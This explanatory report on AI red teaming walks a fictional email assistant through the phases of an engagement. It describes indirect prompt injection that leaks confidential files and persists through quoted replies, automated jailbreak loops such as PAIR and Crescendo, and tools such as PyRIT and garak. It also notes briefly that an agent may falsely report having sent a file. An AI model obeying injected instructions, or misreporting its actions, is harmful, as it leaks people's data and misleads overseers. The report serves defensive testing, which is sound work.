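Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming recognised as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. They note that an AI product is usually one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Attackers go for the weakest point, whatever kind of component it is, so a team that tests only one kind isn't emulating an attacker properly. Cyber red teams already have written rules of engagement, methods of threat modelling and mature tools, while many AI red-teaming tools are research code that nobody regularly maintains. Cyber red teaming has also adapted to big changes before, including the spread of the internet and cloud services.

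Tools limit what testers can find. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools* uses the example of a red team hired to test a bank. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors but could ruin an attempt to talk past the staff. Similarly, a team whose only tool generates jailbreak prompts will report on jailbreaks, even if the system's biggest problem is something else.

Others would keep the fields separate. Sinha and colleagues cite proposals for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and for separate bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws. They also cite the view that fitting AI into cybersecurity will impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. Their source for this is an article by the vendor TrojAI, which also appeared as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*.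 In it, the panellist Gavin Klondike calls AI red teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it includes safety, ethics and system behaviour. But the article also lists programming interfaces and supporting infrastructure as part of AI red teaming, so the two sides agree more about what to test than the dispute suggests.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI and ordinary software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers take the easiest path. They add that components that are secure on their own can combine into an insecure system. Their argument seems right wherever there is an attacker. EchoLeak exploited both Copilot's model and the interface that displayed its answers, and a specialist in only one could easily have missed the other.

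The reply is much weaker where there is no attacker to choose the easiest path, as when a chatbot encourages a grieving user to self-harm. Sinha and colleagues accept that such harms need different expertise, and recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists. That is good advice, but it makes "branch of cyber red teaming" an awkward label for the result. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) gives a different history, tracing public red teaming of generative AI only partly to military and security testing. It also traces the practice to hacking and content moderation as public issues, through which technology companies drew ordinary users into evaluating their systems.

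The case for joint testing teams also leaves open who should receive reports of flaws. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination might have prevented this, but either a new AI centre or an existing security body could have provided it.

A war game at the same institute offers some evidence on how to widen the focus. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes two teams analysing a swarm of surveillance drones that guards a base under one human operator. Both teams used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them. The red team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, devised 21 attacks.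 The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful.

One successful attack exploited the fact that the drones automatically investigated anything ambiguous. The attackers planned to create a distraction and draw a drone away from the real threat, which required no prompt and no tampering with a model, and the defenders had no way to counter it. Another plan, to disguise intruders as friendly troops, failed because the defenders had chosen a tagging system to identify their own side. Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method steers red teams away from focusing only on the AI component. The exercise shows that a team using the method can find such attacks, but without a second red team working in the usual way, it can't show that the method finds more of them.

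### Is the testing too late?

Majumdar and colleagues agree that AI red teams should learn from cybersecurity, and they object to the focus on models. But merging the two fields wouldn't address their other complaint, that companies test systems they have already built. They propose red-teaming every stage of a system's life, which would cover problems that many penetration tests would miss. During design, the team would ask whether people will be able to oversee the system. Once it is running, the team would check whether staff have learned to ignore alerts because of false alarms, and at retirement it would look for sensitive data left in backups.

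The complaint about models is well supported. Majumdar and colleagues partly rely on Microsoft's paper for it, so the two papers aren't independent evidence, but Microsoft's evidence comes directly from its own operations. The complaint about timing rests on argument and analogy. Majumdar and colleagues don't compare projects that brought in a red team early with projects that waited, so their paper doesn't show how many failures an early start would prevent, or at what cost.

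EchoLeak suggests they are partly right. Putting strangers' emails and confidential documents into the same input was a design choice that a sceptical reviewer could have questioned before anyone wrote the filters that later failed. But no reviewer could have worked out from a diagram that each filter had a gap; somebody had to attack the finished product to discover that. Early review therefore adds a lot to late testing but is a poor replacement for it.

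Majumdar and colleagues also admit that the methods they borrow from cybersecurity may not work for AI systems, which behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting. Retesting, for example, clearly needs adapting. After the FFmpeg update, a tester could repeat the original attack and be fairly confident in the result. After a fix for a jailbreak, the tester has to run the same prompt many times and then try reworded versions, since the fix may have blocked only the wording in the report.

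## How is an AI red-team engagement carried out?

An AI red-team engagement begins with an agreement about what to attack and ends with a retest of the owner's fixes. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP (2025) announced an earlier guide in January 2025. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase when OWASP released a draft for comment in July 2026.

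The manual is too new for anyone to know whether teams that follow it find more flaws, but it puts the work in a conventional order. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers much the same work in 15 steps, and the attacks don't start until step 8.

Suppose a company with 400 employees is about to introduce an email assistant. It summarises an employee's mail, searches the company's shared files and sends replies without showing them to the employee first. The company hires an outside red team to test the assistant before launch. The company and all its test results are fictional, but they show what each phase involves and produces.

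### Planning from the damage backwards

Planning produces a threat model, a short list of test objectives and a signed set of rules. Microsoft's red team describes every operation with the same scheme, which it calls an ontology. Its five parts work well as headings for a threat model.

| Part | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete model or application under test | The assistant, with its model, mailbox access, file search and reply tool |
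| Actor | The person the testers imitate, who may mean no harm | An outsider who can only send email; an employee in a hurry |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of an attack, and the method for each stage | Getting text to the model by email, then indirect prompt injection |
| Weakness | Whatever in the system lets the attack work | Strangers' email and company files share one input; nobody approves replies |
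| Impact | The harm that follows | A confidential file leaves the company; an employee pays a fake invoice |

The weakness row is a guess until somebody tests it. The outsider's powers are modest but realistic. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which proposes a defence for email assistants, assumes the same attacker, someone who can send email and knows the published techniques but can't see the model's weights or the inside of the application.

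Microsoft's team recommends starting with impact, although it comes last in their scheme. The planners first choose the harms that would matter, by asking what the system can do and where people will use it, and then work back to the routes an attacker could take. If they started from their favourite jailbreaks, they might spend a week on a harm this company could tolerate, such as the assistant writing offensive limericks. To test whether a confidential file could reach a competitor, for example, they have to find out which files the assistant can open, who can supply text that it will read and how information could get out.

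The team's 80-plus operations gave it experience with many kinds of product, but they don't show whether working backwards is the better method, because Microsoft hasn't published results from operations planned the other way round. Working backwards also finds only the harms that somebody thought of. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests brainstorming with the product's managers, risk staff and subject experts, and inventing typical users to see how their requests might go wrong. It would still be sensible to leave a few days for unplanned exploration.

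For the email assistant, the company and the testers settle on three objectives.

| Objective | Whom the testers play | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. See whether confidential data can leave the company | An outsider who can only send email | The assistant sends any part of a planted file to an outside address |
| 2. See whether a summary can mislead the employee | The same outsider | The summary presents the outsider's bank details as a real supplier's |
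| 3. See whether replies go wrong without an attacker | An employee who writes short, vague requests | A reply goes to the wrong person, or promises something the employee didn't ask for |

The last column needs agreement before testing starts, because the choice of definition can greatly change the result. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it and the model called the sending tool with the right recipient and content. Of the 208,095 distinct prompts submitted, about 29,000 triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 did so undetected. Both counts are useful, but a tester who counted every tool call as a successful attack would have reported nearly ten times as many successes as would have got past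 the defences.

### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement set the scope, threat model, permitted methods and legal terms of the test. Sinha and colleagues borrow from conventional red teaming the idea that these rules bind both sides. The host says what it wants tested, which attackers worry it most and what form the evidence should take. The red team contributes what it has learned on earlier jobs, keeps to the agreed threat model and puts the host's goals first.

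The host must also give legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and the testers must act in good faith and respect the limits. Under the same scheme, the host writes a disclosure policy that allows publication after a grace period, and the testers follow it when they report flaws. The two sides decide in advance who will run any coordinated disclosure to outside parties. If the host runs the disclosure, it keeps the red team informed.

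Publishing after a grace period suits academic researchers better than consultants, whose clients often want confidentiality. A consultant who gives up the right to publish should still insist on a contract clause that says who will warn the model's developer if a flaw turns out to be in the model itself.

Our fictional company can authorise attacks on its own software but not on the developer's servers. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI developers often don't protect good-faith security research, so somebody has to read the terms before testing starts. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that commercial services may limit the number of queries, and advises against denial-of-service tests that could affect a provider's other customers. For outside testers, it recommends a contract that covers confidential information, security measures and audits, and forbids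 subcontracting.

### Settings, accounts and stop conditions

An AI test also needs a record of the exact configuration, because changing any part of it can change the results. The record should include the model version, the full system prompt, the sampling settings (which control how random the answers are) and every tool with its permissions. If the developer updates the model during the test, the testers can't tell whether an attack stopped working because of a fix or the update, so the company should use a fixed, dated version if the developer offers one.

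The testers work in a staging environment, a copy of the system that real employees don't use. They get two employee accounts, an outside email address they control and a shared folder of invented documents. One document contains a fictitious takeover price that appears nowhere else, so if that figure turns up in an outgoing email, it must have come from that file. The rules cover where the testers will store their logs, who can read them and when the testers will delete them, because a log of successful attacks would also help real attackers.

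Testing in staging protects real people, but staging may behave differently from the live system. The Japan AI Safety Institute accepts testing on the live system if the parties plan for slower service, for alarms and for restoring anything the test damages. It also advises asking security staff to suppress alerts that the testing would set off, but it wants the final report to say whether the operator noticed the attack. A team can't assess detection while alerts are suppressed, so for the email assistant, the company leaves its monitoring on for objective 1 and silences it for the rest.

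Testing stops if a message reaches an address outside the test, if real personal data appears in an output, or if the computing bill passes an agreed limit. The plan names a person to phone in each case. It also tells testers to report urgent flaws without waiting for the written report. Security staff might dismiss a real attack during the test as part of the exercise, so the test emails carry a reference number that identifies them as the red team's. The number is in a part of the message that the model never receives.

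### Reconnaissance and attack surface mapping

In the reconnaissance phase, the testers build a profile of the target by gathering information about its design, behaviour and defences. NeuralTrust gives the example of identifying a system's model family from the way it refuses unsafe requests.

The type of test determines how much of this the testers have to discover. In a black-box test they know only what an outsider would, while in a white-box test they also get the design documents and internal settings. Black-box testing is closer to a real attack, but an attacker may have months and the red team has two weeks. Our company therefore gives the testers the system prompt and a diagram, but they still have to attack by email alone. Abdelnabi and colleagues made a similar compromise in their contest, where participants knew which defences they faced and roughly how each one worked, but not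 the system prompt or the exact tool names.

Testers usually can't look inside a commercial model, even if they can inspect everything around it. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists what else to collect, including the versions and permissions of plugins, the existing filters, earlier red-team results, and whether the system trains on what users type. Where the model's output goes also matters, because if another program runs it as code or a database query, a successful injection could do far more damage than a bad summary.

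In attack surface mapping, the testers identify every point where somebody can reach or influence the system, then produce a diagram and a detailed test plan. Strangers can send the email assistant text in a message's subject, body or attachments, and employees can change the shared files. Information can leave through the reply tool, and perhaps through the window that displays the summary, as happened in EchoLeak. The testers check the window, find that it shows only plain text and never loads images or links, and rule out that route.

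The testers then compare the map with the public taxonomies to see what they have missed, and a detailed example can also help. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a similar assistant. One of the attackers' goals it lists is getting the assistant to email a colleague, asking them to approve something sensitive or ignore an alert. A team looking only for stolen files would miss this attack because nothing leaves the company. The testers add it to their notes as a variation on objective 2.

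For each route on the map, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests testing whether the malicious input can reach the model, whether the model then produces the harmful output, and whether that output gets past later safeguards and does damage.

### Exploitation

Exploitation is the attack itself, which produces a set of confirmed failures and a log of everything the team tried. NeuralTrust's account of this phase covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned data, model copying, and attacks hidden in images, audio or generated code. A team picks from these according to its objectives, so our team has no reason to try copying the model.

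The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends testing in three stages. Testers first try many known techniques on the model, then adapt the successful ones to the system and the scenario, and finally run the adapted attacks against the whole system. Automated tools speed up the first stage but produce many false positives, so an expert has to check the reported successes by hand.

Trying several wordings of an attack is important because the wording can greatly affect how often it succeeds. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes attacks on email agents built on six models, with 20 attempts per scenario and a success test fixed in advance. In a scenario about harvesting private data, the full attack succeeded in 12 to 18 of the 20 attempts, depending on the model. Without one element of its wording, it succeeded in only 2 to 7. A tester who tried only the weaker version would have reported a much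 lower risk.

The best attacks also don't have to look technical. One winning email in the LLMail-Inject contest read like a message from a stressed colleague asking for a favour. The contest's filters struggled with such messages, and its text classifiers caught only 60–68% of attacks.

For objective 1, our testers write four malicious emails, each worded differently. They run each one ten times, starting from an identical mailbox, and each time the test employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The company's filter blocks two of the wordings every time. The other two reach the model in all 20 runs, and in 9 of those the assistant searches the shared folder and emails the takeover price to the testers' outside address. The testers then repeat the 40 runs with harmless emails, and the assistant sends nothing. This makes it much less likely that the leaks came from a general tendency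 to send unwanted replies.

For every run, successful or not, the log records:

- the date, the configuration and the contents of the mailbox;
- the employee's request and the emails and files that the assistant retrieved;
- the model's complete output, and each tool call with its recipient and text;
- whether a filter or an alarm reacted;
- the verdict under the agreed definition, and who gave it.

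Failed attempts are worth recording in more detail than a zero. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* separates explicit refusals from attempts in which the agent did something else that did not meet the success test. This distinction is worth copying because an assistant that refuses has in some sense resisted the attack, while one that searches for the right file but gets the address wrong may well leak it next time. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) similarly criticises research that checks only whether a piece of text contains an attack, and instead divides an attack on an email agent into stages. In our example, the agent opened the confidential file in 6 of the 11 runs without a leak.

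Objective 2 produces no failures in 40 runs. Objective 3 produces 4 failures in 30 runs. In each one, the employee asks the assistant to "tell Anna yes", and it writes to the wrong Anna.

### Persistence and impact

In the persistence phase, the red team tests whether a compromise can outlast the session it began in, for example by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. The team also tests whether an attacker can push the system into actions that it should not be able to take. It then describes how far an attack could spread and what it would take to remove it.

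The email assistant has no memory feature, but an attack can still persist because the assistant's replies quote the message they answer and stay in the employee's sent mail. The testers delete the malicious email, start a new session and ask about the same topic. In 2 of 20 runs, the assistant finds the quoted copy, follows the instructions again and leaks the figure a second time. An administrator who deleted only the original email would have left the attack in place. The testers also try to reach the second employee's mailbox from the first employee's account and fail every time, which is some evidence that the mailbox permissions work.

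Impact assessment estimates the harm that a successful attack could cause. NeuralTrust describes it as measuring what data was exposed, how far the damage could extend and how serious the finding is on a consistent scale. The takeover price was fictitious, so the company can learn little about real harm from it alone. An administrator lists the files that a typical employee's account can open in the live system, without opening any of them, and finds about 300 marked confidential. The phase produces that figure, a severity rating and an account of who would be harmed, in this case the company, its customers and anyone named in the files.

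### Reporting a finding

The red team's report should let someone who wasn't there repeat the test and decide what to do. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks for the dates, preconditions, routes of attack and scenarios tested. For each successful attack, it asks for the actual inputs and responses, the reason for calling it a success, the likely risk and whether the operator noticed. It also asks for any high-risk scenarios the team chose not to run for ethical or legal reasons, because a reader might otherwise assume the system was safe against them.

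This is the finding from objective 1. The full report would attach the test emails in a restricted appendix.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | An outsider's email can make the assistant send out confidential files |
| Severity | High |
| System | Release candidate in staging; configuration record attached; automatic replies on |
| Actor | Anyone who can email an employee, with no account and no inside knowledge |
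| Technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Precondition | The employee asks for a summary while the email is in the mailbox |
| Result | 9 leaks in 40 runs, or 9 in the 20 runs that got past the filter; none in 40 control runs |
| Persistence | 2 leaks in 20 runs after deletion of the original email |
| Evidence | Run logs, tool calls and copies of every leaked message |
| Detection | No alarm during any leak |
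| Weakness | The model reads strangers' email alongside company files and can send replies without approval |
| Possible impact | A typical account can open about 300 confidential files |
| Recommendation | Before launch, turn off automatic replies and require approval of every message; then redesign the assistant to fix its list of actions before it reads any mail |
| Retest | Repeat the original runs, and add new wordings; any message sent without approval is a failure |
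| Owner | The product manager for the fix; the chief operating officer for the residual risk |

The testers rate the finding high because the attacker needs only an email address, the employee makes no mistake and nobody would notice. They don't give it the top rating because the assistant can't reach other employees' mailboxes. Another team might reasonably rate it differently, so the company and the testers agreed on the scale during planning. The result of 9 out of 40 applies only to these four wordings, not to every email an attacker could write.

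The recommendation has limits too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers asking the user to approve each consequential action, and warns against exempting messages to colleagues, because an attacker may want to deceive a colleague. Approval also depends on the user being alert, and even an alert user could miss data hidden in invisible characters. Fixing the plan in advance is stronger in this case because the employee asked only for a summary, so a plan made before the assistant opened any mail would not include sending a message. But if the employee had asked for a reply to the attacker, the plan would include sending one, and the malicious email could still influence its content.

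The Japan AI Safety Institute separates this report from a second one, which the product's managers write. The red team describes the risk to the system, and the managers explain how it affects the business and which remedies to use. This division is useful because outside testers rarely know what a leak would cost the business. But it also lets the managers play down the findings, so senior leaders should be able to read the red team's report.

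### Remediation

Remediation produces a fix, a way to detect the attack, and a test that will catch it if it returns. According to NeuralTrust, the manual pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, and adds successful attacks to the tests that run automatically whenever programmers change the software. For the email assistant, the security staff write an alert for any reply to an address that doesn't appear in the employee's request or in the conversation being answered, and the 40 runs become a standard test.

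The company also cleans up by closing the test accounts, deleting the planted files and turning its silenced alarms back on. After the fix, the testers return to attack again. OWASP's *AI security testing* likewise places a retest after the repair and the calculation of residual risk.

### Bare models, chat applications and agents

The same eight phases suit other targets, but testers divide their effort differently. With a bare model, they look mainly for jailbreaks, memorised data, and false or harmful answers, and they need a written policy to decide which answers count as failures. They can only estimate the eventual impact of these failures, because it depends on products that may not exist yet. They may also have to read a lot of disturbing material. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting testers' exposure to it and offering them support afterwards.

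A chat application adds a system prompt, filters, retrieved documents and a known group of users. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* uses the example of a furniture shop's chatbot. A customer might try to return somebody else's order, or paste in a stranger's malicious prompt that leaks the customer's own data through a link. Someone could also get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and post a screenshot. The red team therefore needs accounts for several customers, to check whether one can reach another's data, and people who can judge tone and advice.

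When red-teaming an agent, testers spend most of their effort on tools, permissions and persistence. Testing an agent is more dangerous because a successful attack might delete a file or send a real message, so isolated accounts and stop conditions matter most here. But failures are often easier to judge. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose email partly because a tool call leaves a clear record of whether the attack worked.

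### When to test

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends analyzing risks from the attacker's point of view as early as product planning and running the first full exercise before release. Its schedule leaves time to fix flaws found in the exercise. If the exercise ended the day before launch, managers would have a strong reason to accept those flaws. Testing before release is even more important for developers who release a model's weights because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

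The institute recommends testing after release, both periodically and whenever something important changes, such as the model, the system prompt, the safeguards or the kind of data the system receives. These tests can be smaller. Our company might rerun its standard attacks after every model update, test the new routes when it gives the assistant access to a calendar, and hire the red team for a full engagement once a year. If the developer updates the model without warning, the company should also run the standard attacks on a regular schedule, because it won't know when the model has changed.

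## What can be automated, and what skills do people still need?

Rerunning the standard attacks on the email assistant can reveal that an old attack has started working again, but it can't produce new attacks. Red teams can use one model to generate new attacks on another instead of writing each one by hand.

### Attacker, target and judge

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, describe the usual arrangement. A person sets an objective, an attacker model writes inputs, the target responds to them, and a judge model evaluates the responses. For the email assistant, the objective might be to make it send the planted takeover price to an outside address. One round would go like this:

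1. The attacker model reads the objective and writes an email.
2. The testing software puts the email in the mailbox, asks the assistant for a summary and records what it does.
3. The judge scores the result, perhaps 1 if the assistant ignored the email, 5 if it opened the confidential file and 10 if it sent the price.
4. The software shows the attacker model its email, the assistant's response and the score, and asks for a better attempt.

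The software repeats these steps until the score passes a threshold or the budget runs out. The attacker model's weights don't change, so it improves only because its input contains a growing record of its attempts and how well each one worked. A graded score helps because an email that got the assistant to open the right file is worth retrying with small changes, while one the assistant ignored probably isn't. A bad judge can ruin the exercise, because the attacker works towards a high score whether or not the score reflects real harm.

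This is roughly how Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) works, a common method that needs no access to the target's internals. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes two related methods. Tree of Attacks with Pruning develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones, while Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

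Srivastava and colleagues describe other variants. Some developers fine-tune the attacker model so that it learns permanently from its successes. Others split a harmful request between text and an image so that neither looks suspicious alone. One attacking agent, ARMs, chooses among more than ten strategies. It mostly uses the one that has worked best so far but sometimes picks another at random, which stops it from settling on a mediocre strategy too early.

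The judge's task can also change. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the score also reflects how far an injected instruction diverted the agent's whole run, even if the attack did not reach its goal. This method beat fixed templates and other automatic attacks on four sets of tasks, though the main target was a small model, Qwen3-4B.

The best argument for this automation is that fixed tests can be badly misleading. Srivastava and colleagues cite research on defences that had stopped nearly every attack in fixed tests. Attackers who adapted to each defence's design then got past them more than 90% of the time. Some of the attackers had human help, so the result supports adaptive testing in general more than it supports full automation.

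Choosing an attacker model is difficult because safety training makes many models refuse to write attacks. Srivastava and colleagues suggest older models, which tend to refuse less. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had to switch off their attacker model's reasoning mode to stop it refusing. But when they repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model as the attacker, its attacks succeeded more often. A team with authorised access to a stronger model that will write attacks should therefore use it rather than fall back on an older one.

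Automated red teaming is also biased towards English. Srivastava and colleagues point out that safety filters work best in English and that a red-teaming agent calls models with the same bias, so running more attacks won't fix the problem.

Their review is a better guide to methods than to the size of the field. Its search accepted any abstract containing a general word such as "automated" or "algorithmic", so the 4,340 records it kept probably include many papers that have nothing to do with red teaming. Its claim that publications on automated red teaming roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025 is therefore very weak. The search also left out the preprint server where the reviewers say most of the articles appear.

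### What PyRIT and garak do

Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool) is a free toolkit for building such loops. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, and by early December the current version was 1.2.1. The toolkit includes a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a browser interface for testing by hand and a programming framework for custom attacks. It can translate or encode prompts, run attacks over several turns, score the answers and log everything.

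The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) assesses how well the toolkit suits agents. Its main criticism is that PyRIT examines what a model writes, so it can show that a model agreed to misuse a tool but not whether the tool ran. The evaluators also found no way to track an agent's internal state or test several agents working together, and no official library of ready-made attacks. The first gap is the most serious for the email assistant, because a model may write that it has sent a file when it hasn't, or send one without mentioning it. The testers therefore need the reply tool's log.

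Part of the evaluation is out of date because it predates PyRIT 1.0.0. The evaluators complained that PyRIT had few built-in connections to other companies' products. Microsoft now lists connections to Anthropic, Google and Amazon services, among others, and PyRIT can operate a complete application through a web browser. Microsoft's description of version 1.2.1 doesn't mention recording an agent's tool calls or internal state, so testers should still plan to collect those themselves. PyRIT isn't meant to find network intrusions or ways around a login, and it would probably have missed the FFmpeg flaw in Microsoft's video application.

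NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* runs ready-made probes for jailbreaks, data leakage, prompt injection, toxic language and false statements, then uses detectors to check the answers. Some probes are fixed, and others adapt to the target. NVIDIA compares the tool to nmap, a standard network scanner. Cankurt's *Garak* counts more than 50 probe modules and reports that version 0.15.0 added a multi-turn attack and a probe for agents' tools. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* dates that version to May 2026 and version 0.17.0 to September.

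Rubinlake recommends garak as a baseline before release but warns against basing a release decision on its scores alone. That warning seems right for PyRIT too. Neither tool comes with tests for whether a system reveals this company's secret takeover price or sends a reply to the wrong Anna, so somebody has to write them. A team with little time could reasonably run garak first to look for well-known weaknesses, then use PyRIT to test for the few harms that matter most to the company.

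### AI agents as testers

PyRIT needs an expert to choose attacks, configure them and interpret the results. The security vendor Dreadnode has built an agent to do much of this work. The operator describes an objective in ordinary language, and the agent selects attacks from a set of more than 45, runs them, scores the answers and drafts a report.

Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode tested the agent on Meta's Llama Scout, a 2025 model. They gave the agent 68 goals, such as producing ransomware or a biased job advertisement. It used three attack methods and five settings for altering the prompt, one of which left it unchanged. The agent completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

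The paper reports a success rate of 85%, which matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak, and another 20 produced partial compliance. The other 152 findings must have been refusals, and the system rated exactly 152 findings as low severity. About 60% is a much fairer success rate. Even that figure calls for caution, because the same model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged them.

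Dheekonda and colleagues claim in their paper's title to cut the work "from weeks to hours", but they didn't time a human team on the same job. They expect a full engagement to take days, and they acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. Their study shows that an agent can take over most of the programming, but it is still unclear whether the agent attacks as well as a good human tester.

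Other experiments in 2026 used agents to attack agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that in customer-management tasks, the attacking agent's success rate was about 37% on the first attempt, over 85% within three attempts, and close to 100% within ten.

However, the attacking agent had feedback that a real attacker may lack. An outsider who emails the company's assistant sees nothing unless the attack works, and so can't tell a near miss from a complete failure. The three-attempt figure may be too pessimistic for a private system, but it is more realistic for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practice on their own copy.

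*AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes tests of OpenClaw in which the model DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote the attacks. The first 500 successful attacks covered all nine of the study's risk categories and all twelve of its attack strategies. This is impressive coverage for an automated system, but the count would not include any risk outside those nine categories.

### Which of Microsoft's limits still hold?

In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues argued that automation should support human testers rather than replace them. They based this on operations that ended in October 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so each of their reasons should be re-examined.

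Their first reason was that people have to choose which risks to test. For example, a small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text, doesn't need tests with encoded instructions, and a weak model may know too little chemistry to be dangerous. People also have to notice new kinds of harm, because existing benchmarks can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Microsoft's team began to study persuasion because newer models seemed likely to be better at it.

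Feffer and colleagues tested how much the choice of risk and the wording of the instructions affect an automated exercise. They took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises, including ones by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacker model then used each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers ran each attack against five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

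Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Those factors would raise the average success rate of about 17% to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively. These differences are modest, but some individual ones were larger. On the model GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general terms, but only about 5% did when they named a more specific harm. A team that tested only the specific version could have concluded that the model was much safer than it was.

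Instructions with examples also did better than those without, at 21.7% against 14.4%. That result is less certain because the researchers didn't add or remove the examples themselves, and the five original sets differed in other ways.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that humans still shape the results through the instructions they write. The experiment shows that instructions matter, but not that a person has to write them. A model did the rewriting, and nobody compared people with models at choosing what to test. A better reason to involve people is that the company will bear the consequences. A model can suggest many possible harms, but the company's managers have to decide which ones they could tolerate.

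Of the limits on automation, the one on system-level reasoning has probably weakened most. Microsoft's testers combined several weaknesses by hand to extract private data, and the agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* now combines different attack skills automatically. But a high score on a platform's set tasks doesn't show that an agent would find an attack route nobody had listed, such as the way Copilot's display leaked data in EchoLeak. A human tester should at least check the map of the system before the automated attacks begin.

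Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges worked well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons, where experts had to decide whether some answers were dangerous. Today's models know far more about these subjects, so the gap has probably narrowed. Srivastava and colleagues still recommend regular human checks for cybersecurity misuse and harmful biological content, but their search ended in December 2025 and they don't test the latest models. Until someone tests those models, a sensible compromise is to have an expert check a sample of the judge's verdicts and every verdict that could stop a release.

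Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the later stages of training had used only English, refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues were less sure about languages with little training data.

Writing attacks in other languages no longer requires many people. Srivastava and colleagues describe JailBench, a Chinese test set whose developers started with 540 harmful prompts and used an automated system to expand them to 10,800. But someone still has to decide what counts as harm. JailBench follows an official Chinese security standard, and one of its categories is "harmful ideology". A company in another country might not count answers in that category as failures, and it will have local concerns that JailBench doesn't cover. People with cultural knowledge are still needed, mostly to write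 the definitions and check doubtful cases.

The last limit concerns replies to users in distress. Microsoft's testers held long conversations with a chatbot, playing people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. They worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and sort the possible harm to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues also wanted testers to ask themselves whether a reply made them uncomfortable.

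A model can now simulate a distressed user cheaply, and another can judge thousands of conversations against the guidelines. None of the 2026 experiments described above shows that the second model's judgments would match a clinician's. Dreadnode's agent got Llama Scout to produce self-harm instructions, which are fairly easy to recognise. A warm, polite reply that gradually encourages a grieving person to stop talking to their family is much harder to spot. For now, people with relevant training should read a good share of these conversations, including some that the judge model passed.

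### Who does the work, and how do they learn it?

These tasks require people with different skills. For the email assistant, a penetration tester could examine the mailbox permissions and the software around the model. Someone with machine-learning experience could run the automated attacks and work out how many repetitions they need. A member of the accounts staff could tell in an hour whether a misleading summary would get a fake invoice paid. In a small team, one person may fill two of these roles, but few people could fill all three.

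A penetration tester who moves into AI red teaming already knows how to map a system, combine small flaws and write up a finding. The main gaps are usually statistics and an understanding of how models learn. Nair (2026), in *The Shared Language Needed to Secure and Govern AI Systems*, proposes a study path with five stages:

1. statistics, machine learning and the main AI threats;
2. governance, risk and privacy;
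3. security controls, red teaming and monitoring;
4. audit evidence, and ways to test a model's output;
5. building a very small model with free online tools.

This path suits a security manager, but it has only one line on red teaming, and a tester should start the practical work much earlier. A tester can learn how training works by building a small model, but will learn little about prompt injection that way, so they also need to practise on an agent with tools in an isolated environment. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that beginners may find PyRIT too complex and points to Microsoft's standalone courses on it.

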